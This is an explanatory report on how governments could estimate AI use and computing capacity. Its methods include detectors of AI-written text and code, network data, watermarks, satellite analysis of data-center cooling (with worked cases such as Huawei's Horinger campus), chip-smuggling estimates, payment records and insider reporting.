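Checking 2,000 complaints a month with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost only about $650 a year, based on Desai and colleagues' figure of $27 per 1,000 documents. But the ministry would be sending citizens' letters to an AI company, and the same models can identify human authors. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews and the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A statistical office would do better to delete names, run an open detector on its own computers and keep only the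 totals.

### AI-written code

The best-known estimate of AI use in programming also comes from a classifier. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognize AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of a program). They ran it on more than 30 million contributions that 160,097 developers made to GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code.

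By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, up from about 5% in 2022. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, published by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, puts the share at 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. These are among the few figures a government can use to compare its country with others without any company's logs. They exclude firms' private code and programs in languages other than Python, and they predate most of today's coding agents, which write and change code with little supervision.

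Rerunning an old classifier is not enough to update estimates of AI use, because the signs of AI authorship change. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) compares human code with code from four models and finds that older models wrote fewer comments than people do, while newer ones write more. A classifier that had learned to treat sparse comments as a sign of AI would count the newer models' frequent comments as evidence of human authorship.

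*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three specialized detectors on code from seven AI tools. Two of them labeled almost everything as AI-written, which gave them 50% accuracy because half of each test set was AI code. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, did far better. These results are stronger evidence that detectors can fail than of how often they fail, because the test used only 18 programming problems and mostly older tools.

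An outdated detector can also produce a false trend. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran existing detectors on eight software projects and found that the share of code that looked AI-written fell between 2021 and 2025. Over that period, Google and Microsoft reported that AI was writing 20% to 30% of their code. It is more likely that the detectors failed to recognize newer models than that programmers stopped using AI, but Ji and colleagues had no confirmed examples to check this against.

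### What network operators can see

Encryption hides the contents of a chatbot conversation from the companies that carry it, but they still need to know where to send the data. When someone opens ChatGPT, their device looks up the site's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and then exchanges data with that address. An internet provider can usually see which service a household contacted, when, and how much data passed in each direction. It can't read the prompts, so it can't tell whether someone is using the chatbot for homework or for fraud.

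Since February 2025, Cloudflare, a US network company, has published daily popularity rankings of AI services based on anonymized lookups from its public DNS service (Cloudflare, 2025). Phone apps make lookups too, so the data covers app use that website panels miss. Cloudflare has an unusually broad view because it answers about 67 million DNS queries a second across all its services.

A ranking shows that ChatGPT is ahead of Claude but not by how much. It can also rank a service too low. Gemini came seventh in late August 2025, but the software developer Simon Willison suspected that the ranking missed people who used Gemini through google.com. Even the raw number of lookups would be a poor measure of visits, because devices store an address for a while before looking it up again.

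What an operator can learn depends on how the AI reaches the user:

| Activity | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| A student uses ChatGPT in a browser | A connection to OpenAI |
| A shopper reads an AI summary in Google Search | A connection to Google, like any other search |
| A bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud | A connection to Amazon, perhaps among many others |
| A bookkeeper uses an assistant built into accounting software | A connection to the software company |
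| A laboratory runs an open-weight model on its own computers | Nothing outside the laboratory |

The amount of data sent over a network is a poor guide to how much AI someone uses. A 1,000-word answer is about six kilobytes of text, far smaller than a typical photo, and an agent might work for an hour before sending back one line. The timing of requests is more informative. If an office contacts an AI company's API every few seconds all night, a program is probably making the requests.

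To get more than rankings, a government would need data from internet providers, within the legal limits on bulk collection. It could ask them for weekly totals by region and service, which would be enough to track adoption. It doesn't need household records for statistics, and those would reveal much more, such as who contacts a companion chatbot every night.

### Watermarks, labels and agent identifiers

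AI use would be easier to measure if AI systems marked their output. Ji and colleagues describe a common watermark for text. Before choosing each word, the software uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes green words slightly more likely. Readers won't notice, but anyone who can reconstruct the lists can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

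Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. A human text of 200 words would contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million human texts.

But the provider has to add the watermark, and the government needs either the method for reconstructing the lists or a checking tool from the provider. Ji and colleagues also cite evidence that watermarks can make answers less coherent, which gives providers a reason not to use them. Even a perfect watermark would identify only the AI system, not the user or the purpose.

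A provenance label is a record attached to a file showing which tool made or edited it. It suits images and video better than text, because the record is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. A count of labeled files gives a minimum for AI use, but that minimum can jump when another company starts adding labels, even if AI use hasn't changed.

AI agents can also identify themselves to the systems they work with, for example by using their own account, but these identifiers can be incomplete. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for agents' accounts, standard phrases in the notes that accompany each change, tags added to developers' names, and configuration files. They found 850,157 changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, up to late 2025. Searching for the agent's account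 alone would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Cursor, another coding tool, had left configuration files in 28,909 projects by December 2024 but no sign in the changes themselves. A count based on one kind of trace would therefore depend partly on how each company had designed its product.

Combining traces gives a better picture. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found signs of coding agents in 72% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% of older projects. Many of the new projects were themselves about AI agents, so the rate for software in general is probably lower. They also saw strong signs that they had missed some AI use.

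For open-weight models, a government can't rely on any of these marks, because whoever runs the model controls the software that would add them. If the model runs in the cloud, the host can still report totals. For instance, Cloudflare's *No hallucinations here* describes public data on open-model use on the company's hosting service. If people run the model on their own hardware, the government has only what they publish.

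Detectors may recognize text as AI-written but attribute it to the wrong developer. In Desai and colleagues' tests, the best detectors identified the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers. They usually attributed text from Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, to Claude. A government that used these detectors to find out which developers its country depends on could count Chinese models as American. If a laboratory runs an open-weight model privately and publishes nothing, the only outside evidence may be the chips it bought and the electricity it uses.

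## Estimating computing capacity from satellite images, permits and power

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Large data centers usually have their cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. An analyst can estimate the computing capacity inside from the type and size of this equipment, even if the owner publishes nothing.

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, makes such estimates and publishes its method. Its database opened with 13 US sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025) and now lists 99 in several countries. Their computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW), a figure called IT power. With cooling and other overheads, the sites could draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

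### Finding and recognizing a data center

Epoch AI's analysts usually begin with news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, and turn to satellite images once they know roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for a Meta data center nearby.

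Finding a data center from images alone is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, finds that satellite images are good for tracking a known site but poor for discovering one, because a large data center can look like any other big industrial building.

Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the building and look like shipping containers, with no fans. In the United States, the substation that connects the site to the electricity grid appears as a gray lot full of steel frames and transformers. Chinese operators often enclose the substation in a building, as do some in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, so an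 analyst has to know local building practices.

Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, with pixels ten meters wide, are enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters, which generally means buying commercial images. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that these cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Clouds can spoil images, especially in rainy regions.

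Permits add details that satellite images can't show. In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air. The application lists the number and size of the generators, and often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Operators have usually bought enough backup generators to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity gives a second estimate of the site's power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than that, according to Epoch AI. Many local governments outside the United States don't put permits online, and a company may change its plans after it gets a permit.

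Images can show whether a company did what it announced and kept to its permits. The Emirati company Khazna stated on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and part of the foundation was still bare in late August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the company also missed its original opening date. In Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, when the company had permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

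### From fans to chips

To estimate the capacity of a cooling unit, Epoch AI uses the relationship between size and cooling power in the specifications of hundreds of products. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. They then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1, because the equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. A second formula gives the power of the whole site:

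total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power used by its IT equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses these measurements to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons a minute, which puts the capacity at 211.7 MW. The model's estimate is less than 1% below that.

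This match confirms the size of the cooling towers but not the power of the computers. A peak PUE of 1.2 puts the cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, so the first formula would give between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's database record for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW per building. Google may have installed far more cooling than its computers need, as a reserve or to allow for hotter chips later, and a photograph of the towers can't show how much of their capacity is spare.

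The next step is to convert IT power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, the dominant US designer of AI chips, Epoch AI combines the two into a single factor of 1.74.

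Because chips differ in speed, the last formula expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that companies use to train AI models.

The analyst seldom knows which chips a data center holds and has to infer them from the owner and the opening date, using estimates of chip sales. A wrong guess can make the capacity estimate far too high or too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power, including its share of the other equipment. Nvidia's later B200 chip, in the company's GB200 servers, needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. One 79 MW building could therefore hold about 54,000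 H100s, while another with identical-looking cooling towers could hold 38,000 B200s, equivalent to 96,000 H100s.

The Omaha record shows the same effect with Google's own chips. Each of the three completed buildings has an estimated IT power of 79 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the first, which opened in April 2024, holds 40,000 H100-equivalents, and that the third, which it thinks opened in June 2026, holds 111,000. The estimates differ because Epoch AI assumes that Google filled each building with the chips it had at the time. If Google has since replaced the chips in the first building, the record underestimates that building's capacity.

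### How accurate the estimates are

Cooling product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value from another source, such as the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these reference values, so errors at new sites may be larger.

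A further analysis suggests that about 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the real figure. For a site estimated at 100 MW, the real figure would be between 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel when a government adds up many sites. But if the model underestimates a cooling unit that is popular in one country, adding more sites from that country won't correct the total.

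Comparing several kinds of evidence helps analysts estimate a data center's power. For the data center that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from reports of the site's power capacity and others from Epoch AI's own models of cooling and chips. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. Few sites have so many sources, and an analyst studying a foreign data center may have to rely on the cooling equipment alone.

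The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and applied the cooling tower formula, which doesn't work for them. The analysts could tell that something was wrong because the result, 1.5 GW, was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a 50% overestimate from a similar mistake might have looked reasonable.

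Epoch AI's cooling model currently can't be used to estimate the capacity of buildings with no obvious fans on the outside. Amazon's standard data center is one example, and it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists considers this too conservative, and later estimates of power use support its view. Heim and Pilz still have a point about chips, because information about chip type comes almost entirely from other sources.

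### What the database misses

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales. Across this interval, the capacity missing from the database ranges from about a quarter of the capacity it includes to more than twice that amount. Coverage was about 15% when the database opened in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% in September 2026.

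The analysts mostly look for the largest sites first, and they concentrate on those that opened in 2024 or later. Sites under 100 MW are easy to overlook, though together they could hold a lot of computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how detection gets harder as sites shrink:

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
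|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-meter container | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers looks out of place on a building that small. A site with a tenth of that capacity has nothing unusual on its roof. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of an automated image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit. The test also did not measure how often the classifier wrongly flagged ordinary buildings, which would matter in a search of a whole country.

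These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide a data center. An operator could build underground, or put chips in an existing factory that already has cooling and a large power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Some large Chinese data centers fall within this range.

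### Huawei's data center at Horinger

One of them is a campus that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates the campus's capacity from commercial satellite images and public documents, without help from Huawei.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in the North zone have few or no cooling towers. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye excluded these buildings as unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four buildings that appeared complete and had dense cooling. The model estimated their IT power at 286 MW.

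The next task was to find out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had colored "ghosts", which suggested that they were spinning. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown signs of operation. To estimate when the fourth would start running, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on a local government announcement that the builders had filed for completion in September, and allows three more months to install the servers.

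The four buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of computers, but they may not be full. Epoch AI adjusts for this using a report that about 76% of the server racks in the district are occupied, which gives 216 MW for the four buildings and 170 MW for the three that are running. The adjustment depends on that single figure, which covers the whole district and can't be checked with satellite images.

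Cottier and Bye converted power into a number of chips using estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the campus holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B model. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They also checked that Huawei had sold enough chips. It had sold an estimated 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, and the campus would hold about 11% of these. This makes the estimate plausible but doesn't rule out half or twice as many chips.

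Even the top of the interval is far below the capacity of the largest American sites. When the study appeared in November, Colossus 2, a SpaceX data center in Tennessee, had about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or 18 times Horinger's estimate. The gap in power is only about sevenfold (1,246 MW against 170 MW) because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. A government that compared the two sites by power alone would greatly overestimate the Chinese site's computing capacity.

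Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search is useful evidence about China's largest data centers, but it doesn't give a national total. China could have many smaller sites, and Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

The images also show one more building under construction in August 2026. Earlier buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to near-full operation, so Epoch AI expects this one to open in February 2028 and bring the campus to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That projection also assumes that Huawei will have enough of its new Ascend 950DT chips to fill the building.

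### What heat and electricity add

Vapor and moving fans show that a building is running but not how hard. Thermal images, which record temperature and also work at night, could give a better indication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, since their chips and cooling run constantly. It says ordinary satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

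Free thermal satellite images are coarse. Friedland (2025) explored whether images from Landsat 8, a US government satellite, could show the heat of a data center in Atlanta. Each thermal pixel from Landsat 8 covers a square about 100 meters across, so it may combine a hot cooling plant with a parking lot.

SatVu, a British company, offers thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels. In December 2025, it released one that showed heat from the cooling systems and substations of a site in Rockdale, Texas, and described it as revealing "near-real-time activity" (SatVu, 2025). The image was at least about two years old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* explains that the satellite HotSat-1 took it before its camera failed, and the European Space Agency dates the failure to December 2023. The site also belonged to a bitcoin mining company. Bitcoin machines and AI chips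 both give off heat, so a thermal image can show that a site is busy without showing what it is computing.

SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026. UP42's sales page for SatVu images, *SatVu*, includes one of a data center in Abilene. To estimate power from such images, a government would first have to calibrate them in both summer and winter at sites where it knows the power draw.

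Electricity records measure a site's consumption directly. Data centers draw power at a high and nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also run around the clock. So do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified, some as large as 500 MW. An AI site drawing 0.1 MW would be hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The records belong to the utilities, and a government can request them or require companies to report their energy use at home, but not abroad.

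To estimate the computing capacity of a foreign data center, a government can look at the power lines and substations that supply it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers it unlikely that any large data center currently gets its power through buried transmission lines. The paper also argues that governments could share electricity data more easily than other intelligence because the data is less sensitive.

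At Colossus in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of one substation as 150 MW. A third substation that appeared later was about the same size, so an analyst could infer that it would also supply about 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed. Comparing substation sizes works less well where a site has its own gas turbines, because their electricity may never pass through a substation.

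*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that frequent power readings may help show whether a data center is developing AI models or running them for users. Those readings would have to come from the operator or the utility, so a government could not do this with satellites.

### Why capacity is not usage

A capacity estimate shows how much computing a data center could do. To find out how much of it serves users, a government would need two more numbers:

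capacity serving users = total capacity × share in use × share of that work that serves users

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% to 60% of a site's computing capacity is in use, and that 30% to 80% of this work serves users, with the rest going to training, research and other tasks. The share of total capacity serving users would then be between 6% (0.2 × 0.3) and 48% (0.6 × 0.8), an eightfold range even if the capacity estimate is perfect.

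At Horinger, the computing capacity serving users could range from about 2,000 H100-equivalents (the bottom of the capacity estimate's interval, with 6% serving users) to about 68,000 (the top of the interval, with 48%). The errors are unlikely to all point in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is smaller than this thirtyfold range. It is still too large to determine whether people in China use more AI than people in another country.

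Power data only slightly narrows estimates of how much of a data center's computing capacity is in use. Epoch AI finds that data centers' average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of their power capacity. The share of computing capacity in use can be lower, because a chip still draws some power while it waits for data, and chips at work rarely reach the maximum speed on their data sheets.

It is harder to observe how much computing capacity serves users, and the share varies by company. In 2025, Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI. Meta and Google also use AI chips for older parts of their business, such as recommending advertisements. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A government that assumed every large data center was running chatbots would therefore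 count a lot of unrelated work.

It can also be hard to tell who uses a data center. Epoch AI's list of record-breaking data centers names SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus but Anthropic as its user, and rental arrangements like this are often secret. The database marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative". For a Chinese site with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, only as a possible owner and user of the chips.

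The location of data centers is an equally uncertain indicator of where people use AI. A data center in Nebraska can answer questions from Denmark, and a country with no large data centers may use AI heavily. The amount of computing also can't be converted directly into a number of tokens or people, because a small model can produce many more tokens than a large one on the same chips, and one coding agent may use as many tokens as thousands of people asking for recipes.

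Information about a site's purpose can remove some of this uncertainty, but it usually comes from people or documents. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another data center in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans to train models on them. If that is right, an analyst could set the share of those chips' work that serves users close to 100%. This information came from people familiar with the plan, and the cooling towers would probably look the same if DeepSeek later used the chips for training.

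## Tracking chips, money and insider reports

Satellite images seldom reveal which chips a data center holds or who uses them, but sales records, payments and employees sometimes can. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five national technical means, which are methods a state can use without another state's permission. Two of them, remote sensing and energy monitoring, observe data centers directly. The other three, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, provide evidence about what goes into a data center and what happens there. Wasil and colleagues chose these methods to detect forbidden data centers and training runs, so a government that wants to measure ordinary AI use has to adapt them.

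### Counting a country's chips

Chips are easier to count than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a handful of companies also dominate key steps in designing and making them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller sites.

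ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* shows how to add up a national total:

chips in the country = legal imports + smuggled imports + domestic production

computing available to its companies = chips in the country + chips they can use abroad

The second sum for China is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A more exact count would also subtract chips that have failed, been re-exported or gone to foreign customers.

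Customs records show who imported a shipment, when, and at what declared value. But tariff categories are broader than AI chips, and a chipmaker's accounts may list sales by the customer's billing address, which can be in a different country from the data center. Analysts therefore often have to estimate the number of chips from the money spent. Before the United States restricted sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these chips equaled about 220,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who mistook the H20s for H100s at, say, $30,000 each would get 600,000, nearly three times that estimate.

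Export licenses are also a poor guide to deliveries. In January 2026, the United States began reviewing sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a million would equal more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. A government would need shipping records to find out how many arrived.

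Chips made and used in the same country never pass through customs. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture and the use of older chips as ways to evade this kind of monitoring. A foreign government has to estimate local production from factory capacity and sales, as analysts do for Huawei.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had acquired roughly another 1.2 million through legal imports or domestic production. Smuggled chips would make up about 35% of the country's computing capacity on the central estimate (660,000 ÷ 1.86 million), and from 19% to 57% across the interval.

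The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists allege were diverted from legal sales, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI lowers that number for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then raises it for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. For example, 200,000 detected chips would imply a total of 250,000 if investigators catch 80% of smuggling, but two million if they catch 10%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible and uses about 25% as its central value, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method produces a median of about 530,000.

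The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the inputs ranged from 38 to 150 sellers and from 204 to 12,000 chips per seller, which gives totals from about 8,000 to 1.8 million chips. After adjusting for chips that never pass through these sellers, Epoch AI gets a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

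Epoch AI compares its results with estimates from ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. The table shows H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
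| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The intervals overlap, but the three estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its gray-market method and some of its inputs from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three would be wrong in the same direction.

Individual cases show what the records can and can't prove. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors in Florida said a fake real estate company in Tampa was used to send 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In another case, prosecutors accused a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro and others of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifically describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000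 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may be in China or elsewhere, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

Such discrepancies are useful leads for customs officers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has traced chips through university purchases, Southeast Asian shipping routes and the owners of a large importer. But somebody has to follow up the leads, and CNAS (2025) found that the enforcement budget of the US agency responsible for chip export controls had shrunk in real terms, even though the agency had many more rules to enforce. Post-shipment inspections, like those the State Department carries out for arms sales under its Blue Lantern program, could show whether chips are where the buyer said they would be.

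### Where the chips are and who uses them

Even a perfect customs record shows only where a chip is, and the person using it may be in another country. A Chinese company, for example, can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. Reuters' *Top Chinese Firms Train AI Overseas to Access Nvidia Chips* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. Since November 2026, US license rules have covered some of these arrangements.

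Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and foreign companies rent 60,000 of them, while its own companies rent 200,000 abroad. Its companies then use 240,000 chips, 40,000 at home and 200,000 abroad. A government that judged the country's AI capability by its chip imports would underestimate it by more than half.

The cloud company knows who its direct customer is, but that customer may be a reseller or a subsidiary registered in a third country. Customs officers can't resolve this, because no goods cross a border when a lease is transferred. Banks may be able to help, since the customer still has to pay.

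### What payments could show

A payment record typically contains a payer, a recipient, a date and an amount. Card companies could give a statistical office monthly totals of payments to AI providers by region. For household subscriptions, this would be faster than a survey and wouldn't depend on people's memory.

Estimating the number of users from spending requires assumptions about what each user pays. Suppose residents pay one chatbot provider $10 million a month. If everyone has a $20 plan, the provider has 500,000 subscribers. If 5% have a $200 plan and the rest have the $20 plan, the average payment is $29 and the provider has about 345,000. People who use the free version don't appear in spending data, and someone who subscribes through a phone's app store may appear to be paying Apple or Google.

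Tax records cover some of the same spending. In the EU, companies that sell digital services to consumers in several countries can report the VAT they owe through a single quarterly return, which breaks sales down by country. For a company that sells little besides a chatbot, this would give a good estimate of consumer spending in each country, but a return from Microsoft would combine AI sales with sales of games, storage and office software.

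Business spending on AI is harder to isolate for the same reason. A bank's monthly payment to Amazon may cover databases, websites and several AI models, and only the itemized invoice separates them. A tax authority could request invoices in an audit, but only from a few companies at a time. Spending also becomes a worse measure of use when prices change. If the price per token halves while a company's bill stays the same, the company is using twice as many tokens.

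Banking records are better for finding large purchases of hardware. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag unusual purchases of AI chips and comparing the reports with customs data. US banks already file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one such report exposed an international bribery scheme and helped authorities seize more than $100 million. Similar reports on AI chips could flag a small property company that suddenly bought millions of dollars' worth of servers. They could miss a buyer who spread the purchases over several shell companies, and they wouldn't show what the chips were used for.

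Payment data, like internet providers' household records, identifies people. Card companies and tax authorities could calculate the totals themselves and send them to the statistical office without names.

### What insiders can report

An AI company might reserve its strongest model for its own staff, who use it to write code and run experiments. Such a model has no paying customers and no public website, so surveys and web traffic data would miss it. An engineer at the company could tell a regulator that the model exists, how many employees and AI agents use it, and what they use it for. The engineer might also know what share of the company's chips serves customers. Without that figure, it is hard to estimate usage from computing capacity.

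*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, because they have worked in other fields and can cover many kinds of claims. This judgment is not based on a measured detection rate. An insider may know about only one team or have a grievance against the employer, so a regulator should look for details it can check. For example, if an insider reports that a building holds 50,000 H100s, an analyst could check whether its cooling equipment is consistent with the roughly 73 megawatts of IT power those chips need.

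To encourage reports, Wasil and colleagues propose anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and financial rewards. They follow the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. After three people reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, the bank paid $415 million to settle the case and the whistleblowers received $83 million, or 20%. This design works less well for usage data, because there is no penalty to share if a company is using a secret model legally.

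Legal protection has a similar gap. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects employees, contractors and others who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, and it lets them report directly to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, specifically protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They can report violations of the act or catastrophic dangers, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. But neither law was written to collect statistics, so an engineer who discloses how many tokens the company's internal agents use each day, with no sign of a violation or danger, may break a confidentiality agreement without gaining any protection.

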